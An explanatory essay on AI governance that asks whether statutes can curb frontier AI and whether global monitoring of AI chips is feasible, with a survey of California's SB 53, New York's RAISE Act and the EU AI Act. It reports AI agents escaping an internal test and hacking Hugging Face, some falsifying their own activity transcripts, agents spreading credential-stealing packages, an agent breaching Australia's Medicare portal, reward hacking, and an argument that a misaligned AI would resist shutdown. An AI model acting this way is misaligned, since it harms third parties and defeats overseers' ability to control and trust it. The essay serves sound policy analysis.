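# Why legislation is thought inadequate to frontier AI risk, and whether a global monitoring regime for AI computing is feasible

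## The two claims and the terms needed to follow them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Unlike older AI programs, which each did one job, general-purpose systems can write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said publicly that they are building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and laws in California and New York that place transparency and safety duties on frontier developers took effect in 2026. Many people who fear superintelligence think such laws cannot contain it, and some of them conclude that only worldwide monitoring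 of AI computing hardware could.

That view joins two claims. The first is that legislation is too weak, too slow or too local to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. A company can pay a fine and carry on, a rule can be out of date before it takes effect, and a national law mostly stops at the border. The second is that a global monitoring regime, meaning the institutions, inspections and devices that would track AI chips and AI development across countries, could prevent one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" makes a similar argument about destructive technologies in general. The second claim needs its own evidence because it does not follow from the first. If legislation fails because governments will not restrain an industry they depend on, a treaty among the same governments may fail for the same reason.

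### Why a failure might be permanent

Legislatures often regulate a dangerous technology after it has hurt people, and they improve the rules as accidents accumulate. The worry about superintelligence is that a bad enough first failure would leave nobody able to fix the rules.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) distinguish this danger from other disasters AI might bring in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.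 They write that humanity could probably survive an AI-assisted war or an engineered pathogen, but could not recover from an AI able to disempower people permanently.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a space probe. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher's group also works. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander by hand once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so NASA could not correct the error and never regained contact. Humans can correct an AI system by switching it off or retraining it, but a superintelligence that escaped human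 control would take that ability away.

An analogy cannot show that a superintelligence would behave like this, and researchers differ widely about the odds. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. But for the argument about law, the size of the harm matters as much as its probability, because fines, damages and prison terms all come after the harm is done. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say such penalties are probably suitable for many of the problems AI causes, but argue that preventive rules would be appropriate where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate.

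### Statutes, treaties and verification

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds people and companies within that legislature's jurisdiction. Two recently proposed statutes target superintelligence directly. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it. The proposal defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. His bill lacks government backing. Such bills usually have little chance of becoming law, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), but members often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

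A national law can have some effect abroad through trade. Yudkowsky recalls telling the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a clause to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules.

A treaty is an agreement between states, which each state then has to apply at home, usually by passing statutes. A global regime would therefore consist largely of legislation in many countries at once, along with assurance about what the other countries are doing, which no legislature can supply alone. Verification is the means by which one party establishes that another is keeping an agreement. Most writers on AI have in mind the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities and take inventory of nuclear material.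 Leahy and Alfour also want agreements whose provisions take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to restrain itself before others commit to doing the same.

Enforcement is a further step. If inspectors find an illegal data centre, the other parties must still decide how to respond, whether with sanctions or, in Yudkowsky's proposal, a conventional airstrike if diplomacy fails.

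### Three positions that sound alike

People with opposite aims say that legislation cannot deal with frontier AI, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Yudkowsky wants far more law, and argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence must be effective everywhere to accomplish anything. He would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. His 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, already called for governments to track every such chip sold. MIRI has since developed the idea into the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, similarly advocates a worldwide ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global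 Ban on Superintelligence*. Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, and they oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. This camp considers legislation inadequate if it stops at one country or leaves companies free to build superintelligence by another route.

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, doubts that any rule can govern the global frontier of AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) separates the use of AI within a country, in hiring or medicine for example, from the worldwide development of more capable systems. He says governments can regulate use and already do. He thinks neither statutes nor comprehensive treaties can control development, because outsiders could not verify compliance, states would have strategic reasons to cheat, and too many people would want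 the benefits. He recommends transparency at home, stronger defences, a few narrow international agreements and continued American leadership. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a blunter form of this pessimism as widespread and answers it by listing the jurisdictions that have passed AI laws in the past three years, including the EU, China, Japan and South Korea. The list is a fair reply to anyone who says AI laws are impossible, but it hardly answers Koonin, who accepts that such laws exist and asks what they can do about development elsewhere.

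Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan expect domestic statutes to achieve a good deal if legislators target them properly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, they propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. They leave open how strict the duties should be. They see the regime's main task, at least for now, as helping the public and policymakers understand how large the risks are. They do not offer it as a way to stop superintelligence everywhere, so they and Yudkowsky disagree largely about what the law needs to accomplish.

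Koonin and MIRI, by contrast, disagree about a matter of fact. Nuclear inspection works, to the extent that it does, because inspectors can visit plants and count materials. Koonin says AI development has nothing equivalent to inspect, but MIRI says chips are an equivalent.

### Training, inference and the machines they run on

Engineers build or change an AI model by training it, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. During training, a program shows the network examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are called weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. Training a leading model occupies a huge number of chips for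 months, while inference needs far less hardware for each copy of the model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on real numbers. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to an estimate that Inside Privacy relays in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

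AI chips are specialised processors that perform these operations in bulk. Nvidia's H100 was one of the most common in mid-2025, and writers often measure a stock of mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a large run gets 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s need about a month to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1,000 need about eight years.

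According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an H100 chip costs around $30,000 and draws about as much power as an average American home. Data centres are the buildings that house, power and cool such chips. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of them and use as much electricity as a small city.

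A model's abilities used to depend more on training and less on inference. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time to do so. Other leading developers soon copied the method. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan expected inference compute to contribute about as much to frontier capabilities as training compute, at least for a time. A law that counts only the FLOP used in training would miss that contribution, which is one of their reasons for favoring regulation of companies instead.

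### Why compute is the usual target

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI system. Heim and colleagues give four reasons why compute is the easiest of these to govern. Governments can detect it, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. They can keep chips from particular buyers, because chips are physical goods. They can count the chips and measure what they do. Finally, the supply depends on a few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the main one of a handful that can fabricate AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. Each machine is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The If Anyone Builds It supplement estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade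 to replicate this supply chain.

Compute also matters a great deal to the result of training. Heim and colleagues report that the amount developers use to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

Data and algorithms don't offer a similar means of control. Anyone can copy a dataset, researchers have published many of the methods behind today's models, and ideas can spread without leaving a shipping record. Judging by the staff of the top AI companies, the people with the skill to improve those methods may number only in the hundreds or low thousands, though according to the supplement the true figure could be far higher.

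Koonin is not persuaded by the physical argument. He points out that chips are on open sale and that a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that serves advertising. Anyone with a credit card can rent enough computing from a cloud company to train a model with 70 billion weights, and to an outsider the work would look like weather forecasting. This is a good objection for small projects. But leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and the rented chips are still in a data centre whose owner, as Heim and colleagues note, can see how many chips a customer is using, of what type and for how long. Inspectors can't reach the developer Koonin imagines working from a bedroom, but so far such developers have been a long way from the frontier.

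How long that stays true depends on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Some powerful systems already need relatively little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues expect cheaper computation and better methods to make compute harder to govern over time, and say how much this matters depends on whether the concern is relative or absolute capability. If the concern is whoever is furthest ahead, controlling chips remains useful as long as the leaders use the most chips. The worry about superintelligence is mainly about absolute capability. If people lose control once AI reaches a certain level, a developer who gets there years after the leaders, with a small and unnoticed stock of chips,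 is as dangerous as one who gets there first.

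## Why many think legislation cannot contain the risk

Legislators who want to restrain frontier AI must define what their statute covers. An agency must then find out what developers are doing, judge it against a safety standard and punish those who fall short, which it can do only where it has jurisdiction. Critics see a weakness at each step. Some of their objections would apply to any law, including laws that implement a treaty. Others apply only to laws that stop at the border or are badly drafted.

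### Saying what the law covers

Danger is hard to measure, so a rule usually regulates a proxy that is easier to measure. A speed limit, for example, is meant to make driving safe. A good driver can be safe at 60 miles an hour and a drunk one dangerous at 40, but "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines cases in which a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose and calls this failure governance misspecification.

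The institute borrowed the term from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would score them by racing. Instead, the program steered its boat in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, and the boat crashed into others and occasionally caught fire.

Laws have gone wrong in much the same way. Congress expected digital audio tape to become common in American homes, so in 1992 it put a royalty on digital recording equipment. The law's definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the law did not apply, and the statute was obsolete within six years. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the country, was too broad. It technically covered any new car with automatic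 collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

The nearest precedent for regulating AI is a set of American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the rules defined a supercomputer as any machine theoretically capable of more than 195 million operations a second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could also link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept powerful computing from anyone. Similar controls stayed in force until 2006.

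LawAI expects a compute threshold, which is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, to cover more and more harmless models as computing gets cheaper and to miss dangerous ones as training methods improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard to count. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute spent on the data. Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy. A developer might use a large model that the law covers to find a design that needs less compute, then use that design to train a small model that the law does not cover. A legislature could settle each of these points in several reasonable ways, but developers would have a reason to arrange their work around whichever it chose.

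Some campaigners would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself rather than rely on a proxy. AGI usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most tasks, but these campaigners define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) objects that a rule defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This is slightly overstated, because courts can punish people for creating a risk, as with reckless driving, before anyone dies. But judges know roughly what dangerous driving looks like, whereas researchers disagree about which future AI systems could cause extinction, if any could. A judge would therefore have no settled way to decide which AI systems the ban covers.

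Hernández would ban precursors instead. Her examples, which she offers only as illustrations, are the abilities to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale and to deceive people systematically. She would attach strict liability, which makes a developer responsible whatever its intentions and however much care it took. Her model is nuclear arms control, with its precise quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. (That figure is a yardstick inspectors use for the material that might make one bomb, and not a legal limit, but it has the precision she wants.)

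Deceptiveness in an AI model is harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a developer comes under the law only when it finds a dangerous capability in one of its models, it has a reason not to look. For now, the public depends largely on developers to look for such capabilities. A dangerous capability might also emerge halfway through training, when it is hardest to assess.

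They would avoid both kinds of trigger by regulating the company. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way, partly because financial products change quickly and a lapse in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators instead approve each product, which works because drugs don't change after they leave the factory. A company-based rule would still apply when a developer changed its methods, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. It would also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as poor security for a valuable algorithm.

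A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller developers, and they doubt that even strict controls on powerful models would work without close cooperation between states. For anyone worried about superintelligence this is a large gap, because a developer who built it late and cheaply would be spending far less than $1 billion a year.

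Legislatures are also slow, and by the time they agree on a definition, it may be out of date. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany suggests writing future changes into the statute. A trigger would bring a new rule into force when AI reached a set benchmark, and a sliding scale would gradually tighten a rule as models became more capable. Legislators could decide now, for example, at what point to forbid AI systems from physically making the biological agents they design, or to ban certain models outright. Several AI companies have voluntarily made similar if-then promises, but Skladany considers these insufficient because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide how much safety is enough.

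Contingent laws of this kind could save the months or years that a legislature takes to respond, but they still rely on a proxy, the benchmark. If legislators choose a benchmark that has little to do with loss of control, the law will tighten at the wrong moment or never. LawAI proposes more modest remedies: stating the rule's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret it accordingly, reviewing the rule often, and letting an agency update it quickly. The US Commerce Department has shown that an agency can do this. After it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold slightly modified chips there that complied with the rule. The department banned those too in October 2023, and waived the usual waiting period so that the ban took effect within a week. Even so, the second ban came a year after the first rule. Export officials can tolerate a gap that long,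 but it might be too long for a ban on superintelligence.

Better drafting can therefore reduce the problem of definition, but an international law would still face it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, which the treaty did not forbid. The two governments did not agree on better wording until 1979.

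### Finding out what developers are doing

Even when a law has a workable definition, the agency enforcing it still has to learn what is happening inside a handful of private companies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?* (2026), regulators lack the capacity and expertise to monitor technology companies and cannot investigate every possible violation, so they rely heavily on the companies to do the right thing. But the companies tend to avoid meaningful compliance as far as they can.

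Events at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate this dependence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, began escaping their limits inside the company in May, soon reached the open internet, and hacked other companies in July. OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that matters had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien want superintelligence banned and tell the story with that in mind, but by their dates, outsiders waited at least two months for the company's account and longer for a fuller one.

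A disclosure law could shorten the wait. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they discover, including in unreleased models. Developers might also have to report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk. Koonin, despite his doubts about regulating development, wants a similar requirement for American laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body would read in confidence. He warns that such requirements can decay into "compliance theater", in which companies produce the documents without making anyone safer.

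The shortage of expertise is a serious practical problem but a poor reason to prefer a global monitoring regime to legislation. Money, legal powers of entry and better salaries would help a national agency. An international inspectorate would need them too, and would have to recruit from the same small pool of people who understand the technology.

### Setting a safety standard

Regulation usually assumes that someone knows what counts as safe. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion as a reply to an article in which Miotti called for a treaty, sees no reason to treat AI differently from other technologies that needed a regulatory framework, such as railways, cars, aviation and nuclear energy. It says the best frameworks combined clear government standards with procedures that kept costs down. It proposes developing independent experts to monitor, test and approve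 at least the more powerful AI systems. It also dismisses the fear of losing control of AI as fantasy and argues that AI is more likely to help people survive other threats, such as pandemics, than to destroy them.

The comparison holds only if experts can tell an acceptable system from an unacceptable one. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for superintelligence, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI, which means getting it to pursue goals compatible with human ones. As evidence, they cite failures at easier tasks. Users can still get round a model's restrictions by rewording requests, and models exploit loopholes in their assignments and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These faults have persisted even though companies have commercial reasons to remove them, but a sceptic could answer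 that companies tolerate them because the products sell anyway, and may work harder if lives depended on it.

The post *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues that no existing set of tests can show that an AI would not "go rogue", and that a developer can design a system to pass the particular tests it will face. It also argues that the purpose of a testing requirement is to stop development when a system fails, so anyone who supports mandatory tests as a milder alternative to a halt must expect developers to pass them and must trust the tests. The author doubts both assumptions and concludes that countries would find a halt easier to enforce because they would not have to agree on what counts as safe.

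A reader of the post replies that a law could require a safety case instead of relying on tests. The developer would have to convince independent reviewers with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. The reader argues that uncertainty about how to prove safety is a reason to set a high standard, and that steadily raising the standard is the most likely way to stop development if the evidence turns out badly. The reader also asks what would happen if AI laboratories spent half their resources on making safety cases.

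This is a good reply to the claim that regulators need a finished science of alignment before they can regulate, since they can refuse permission until someone produces one. But if the reviewers are honest and Scher and colleagues are right, no developer of superintelligence would get permission for a long time, and the law would in effect be a ban. The danger is that reviewers would give in to pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake, because they would have no agreed standard for when an argument was good enough.

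Letting the industry write the rules would not help much. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that companies draft binding safety rules under government oversight, modeled on financial regulation. That would bring in the expertise that agencies lack, but companies cannot write rules for aligning superintelligence if they do not know how to align it either.

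Many proposals would have regulators test a model before release, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would probably arise earlier, during training. Users could not detect or correct these properties, so laws on particular uses of AI also do little about this danger. Scher and colleagues would stop development well short of the dangerous level because nobody can predict where that level is.

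This objection, unlike the one about staff shortages, applies to any treaty or statute that lets companies build superintelligence on condition that they make it safe. It does not apply to a law that forbids building superintelligence, because an inspector enforcing the ban has to establish what a company did, which may be difficult, but does not have to judge whether the result is safe.

### Punishing violations

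The penalties in most AI laws are fines, and Hernández worries that companies would treat them as a cost of doing business. She compares the likely result to corporate tax avoidance, in which multinationals stay just inside the law and still achieve most of what it was meant to prevent, perhaps 80% of it, in her impression. The EU's AI Act, which she expects a ban to follow, prohibits the sale or use of certain systems but lets companies build them internally.

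*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* argues against this view, describing voluntary alternatives as weak substitutes for proper liability because companies care about class-action lawsuits and real punishment. That is plausible for fraud, discrimination or a faulty medical product, where victims can sue and a company can lose, but it doesn't apply to extinction. Executives who believe their product might kill everyone, themselves included, already have more to lose than a court could take from them, and those who think the danger is negligible will not expect to pay damages for it.

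Liability that depends on damage fails here, but legislators can choose to punish conduct before any harm occurs. Hernández notes that European companies can face fines for poor data security before anyone steals the data, and that American law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. A statute could similarly punish an unlicensed training run by imprisoning the people responsible. Executives who ignore a remote catastrophe might still care about a likely prison sentence.

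Early enforcement matters all the more because developers can publish a model's weights, after which no court can recall the copies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect developers to publish the weights of highly capable models if governments continue to intervene only lightly. They fear that such models would help people make biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against. They call the light-touch approach "extremely unsafe" because of this danger and the risks of misalignment and war. They also do not think it would last, since governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic importance.

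Many proposed laws aim to stop people from misusing AI, for example to make a virus or attack a computer network. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) call such laws welcome but insufficient, because AGI could cause catastrophes without any human misuser. They also argue that threatening to punish the AI itself would not work if its goals conflicted with human ones. People would want to switch off or reprogram such an AI, and it would expect them to, so it would have nothing more to lose by breaking the law. It would therefore resist, which would give people even more reason to switch it off. Each side would do best by striking first whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace.

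They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. An AI that could profit from trade would have a reason to keep the peace, and would own property that a court could take away. They concede that the scheme fails once people have nothing worth trading. They think that point could be far off, because even an AI that is better at everything might gain by leaving people the tasks on which its own time is least valuable.

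The economics is sound, but it shows only that an AI can gain more from trading with people than from leaving them alone, not that a superintelligence would gain more from trade than from taking their land, energy and machines. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that no court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy one another, since after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Their work on deterrence is more convincing than their remedy, and it suggests that the law should act on developers before they build these systems.

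### Reaching developers abroad

Koonin argues against regulating AI development largely because the work can cross borders. He discusses a recent proposal to supervise frontier laboratories the way governments supervise banks, with examiners in continuous contact with each firm, and prefers it to testing models one by one. But bank examiners have leverage because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found its supervisors intolerable could move abroad, spread its work over several countries or publish its models. The supervisors would also have no authority over developers in other countries.

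Koonin calls the problem structural because he thinks no wording of a law could solve it. He cites the difficulty of verification and the temptation to cheat, but he stresses the domestic pressure on governments that intend to comply. Nuclear restraint mostly deprives a country of a weapon, whereas restraint on AI could deprive it of better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Koonin doubts that any administration could indefinitely resist the doctors, farmers and software developers who want these things. He concludes that rules that slow only Western companies would give the lead to less accountable governments.

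The threat to relocate is weaker than it sounds, because a laboratory could move its staff and model weights abroad in a day but not a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. It would need to find chips and electricity in the new country, and the states that control the chip supply could refuse to sell. The benefits lost would depend largely on what the law forbids. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using today's models and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so doctors would keep the tools they have. They would still lose any benefits that more capable general models might have brought, and Koonin is right that this loss would grow with every year of a ban.

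He and MIRI largely agree about national law on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that checking compliance will probably require international cooperation because the AI hardware supply chain is global, and that competing states may neglect safety if they do not cooperate. Koonin sees the same competition as a reason to expect a comprehensive treaty to fail.

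In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts the objection about borders and concludes that the law must be international. He judges a measure by whether it would prevent superintelligence everywhere, and finds that national bans and partial measures would not. He also rejects violence, which would fail the same test anyway, because an attack on one laboratory would leave the others working.

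He rejects violence but is willing to see states bomb an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails. These positions are consistent if one distinguishes private attacks from force that governments use to uphold a rule they have announced in advance. A government can avoid such force by obeying the rule.

The test is open to question because delay counts for nothing under it. Scher and colleagues, from Yudkowsky's own institute, would prefer a halt of decades, but they accept that even five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race. A national law can also be a step towards an international agreement. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants any American ban to come with a policy of preventing superintelligence abroad, starting with bilateral agreements. Sobel's bill would require the British government to promote a worldwide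 ban. Neither measure would meet Yudkowsky's standard, but a government that has already bound itself can more easily ask others to do the same.

A treaty would need such laws anyway. Under the MIRI draft, domestic police would help intelligence agencies find AI chips, owners would have to report their chips, and dangerous research would be illegal. An international ban could overcome the objection about borders if other countries enforced it, but each country would still need a workable definition of what is banned, competent inspectors, and penalties that take effect early enough. If inspectors suspected a company in Texas of an illegal training run, an American judge might well have to decide whether the company had broken the law.

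## What laws and voluntary pledges have done so far

No American or European law in force by late 2026 limits how capable a model a company may build or requires permission to train one. The laws that single out frontier AI mainly require developers to document how they manage risk and report serious incidents to an agency. This partly supports the pessimists about legislation. But the oldest of these laws has applied to frontier developers only since August 2025, and the stronger bills that would have tested the pessimists' case have not passed.

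### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, which is at least 30,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

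The reporting duty soon looked too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 went on to take part in the attack. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity.

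An incident like this may well fall outside SB 53. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. Other catastrophes must be reported once they cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI says no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

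The compute threshold may also exclude this incident. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and if it took less, the duty to report does not apply to it. When an incident does qualify, the developer only has to give the date, say why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and describe it briefly. The state can't use SB 53 to demand an investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers also send the state quarterly summaries of their own assessments of the risks from using models internally, so how much the state learns from them depends on how much each company assesses.

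Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to recommend amendments, including a definition that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI suggests making an escape, a theft of unreleased weights or an autonomous cyberattack reportable as soon as it happens, whether or not it causes harm. It would apply the reporting duty to every general-purpose model a frontier developer has, including those still in training, and let the state compel records and testimony. With these changes, California would know much more about what developers are doing but would still have no power under SB 53 to stop them.

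New York has enacted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, 2026). It also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is too recent to have much of a record.

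### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and could cost a developer far more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, which began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since then it has also been able to require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a regulator.

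OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. That report is the best evidence so far that a frontier AI law has changed what a government knows, but it is not very strong, because OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly and might have told European officials anyway. LawAI argues that the law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, for reasons that go back to how the law came about.

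European legislators first wrote the act for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but never adapted the definition of a "serious incident" to those models. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company could qualify only as serious harm to property, and lawyers usually read "property" here as physical objects.

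The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, but neither document binds a court. The act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, since it mostly applies to models on the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, but another of its models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale on 9 July. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for the act to apply. An attack by unreleased models alone might never be reported to the AI Office.

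OpenAI seems not to have reported an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why it didn't report this. If so, the Commission could address the problem fairly easily by clarifying its guidelines, which wouldn't require new legislation, and by promising lenient treatment to companies that report everything.

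The EU has postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. These rules concern particular uses of AI, so the delay has little effect on the prospects of controlling superintelligence. But it shows that a government can pass a law and later postpone its hardest requirements.

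### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

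The Australian breach is a hard test for the disclosure laws, because the victim was a government and the developer was one of the most closely watched companies in the world. The laws would have helped little even if OpenAI had complied fully. Under SB 53, developers report to Californian officials, who may share the reports with the federal government and other state agencies but have no express authority to alert a foreign government. European law requires reports to European authorities, and LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to them.

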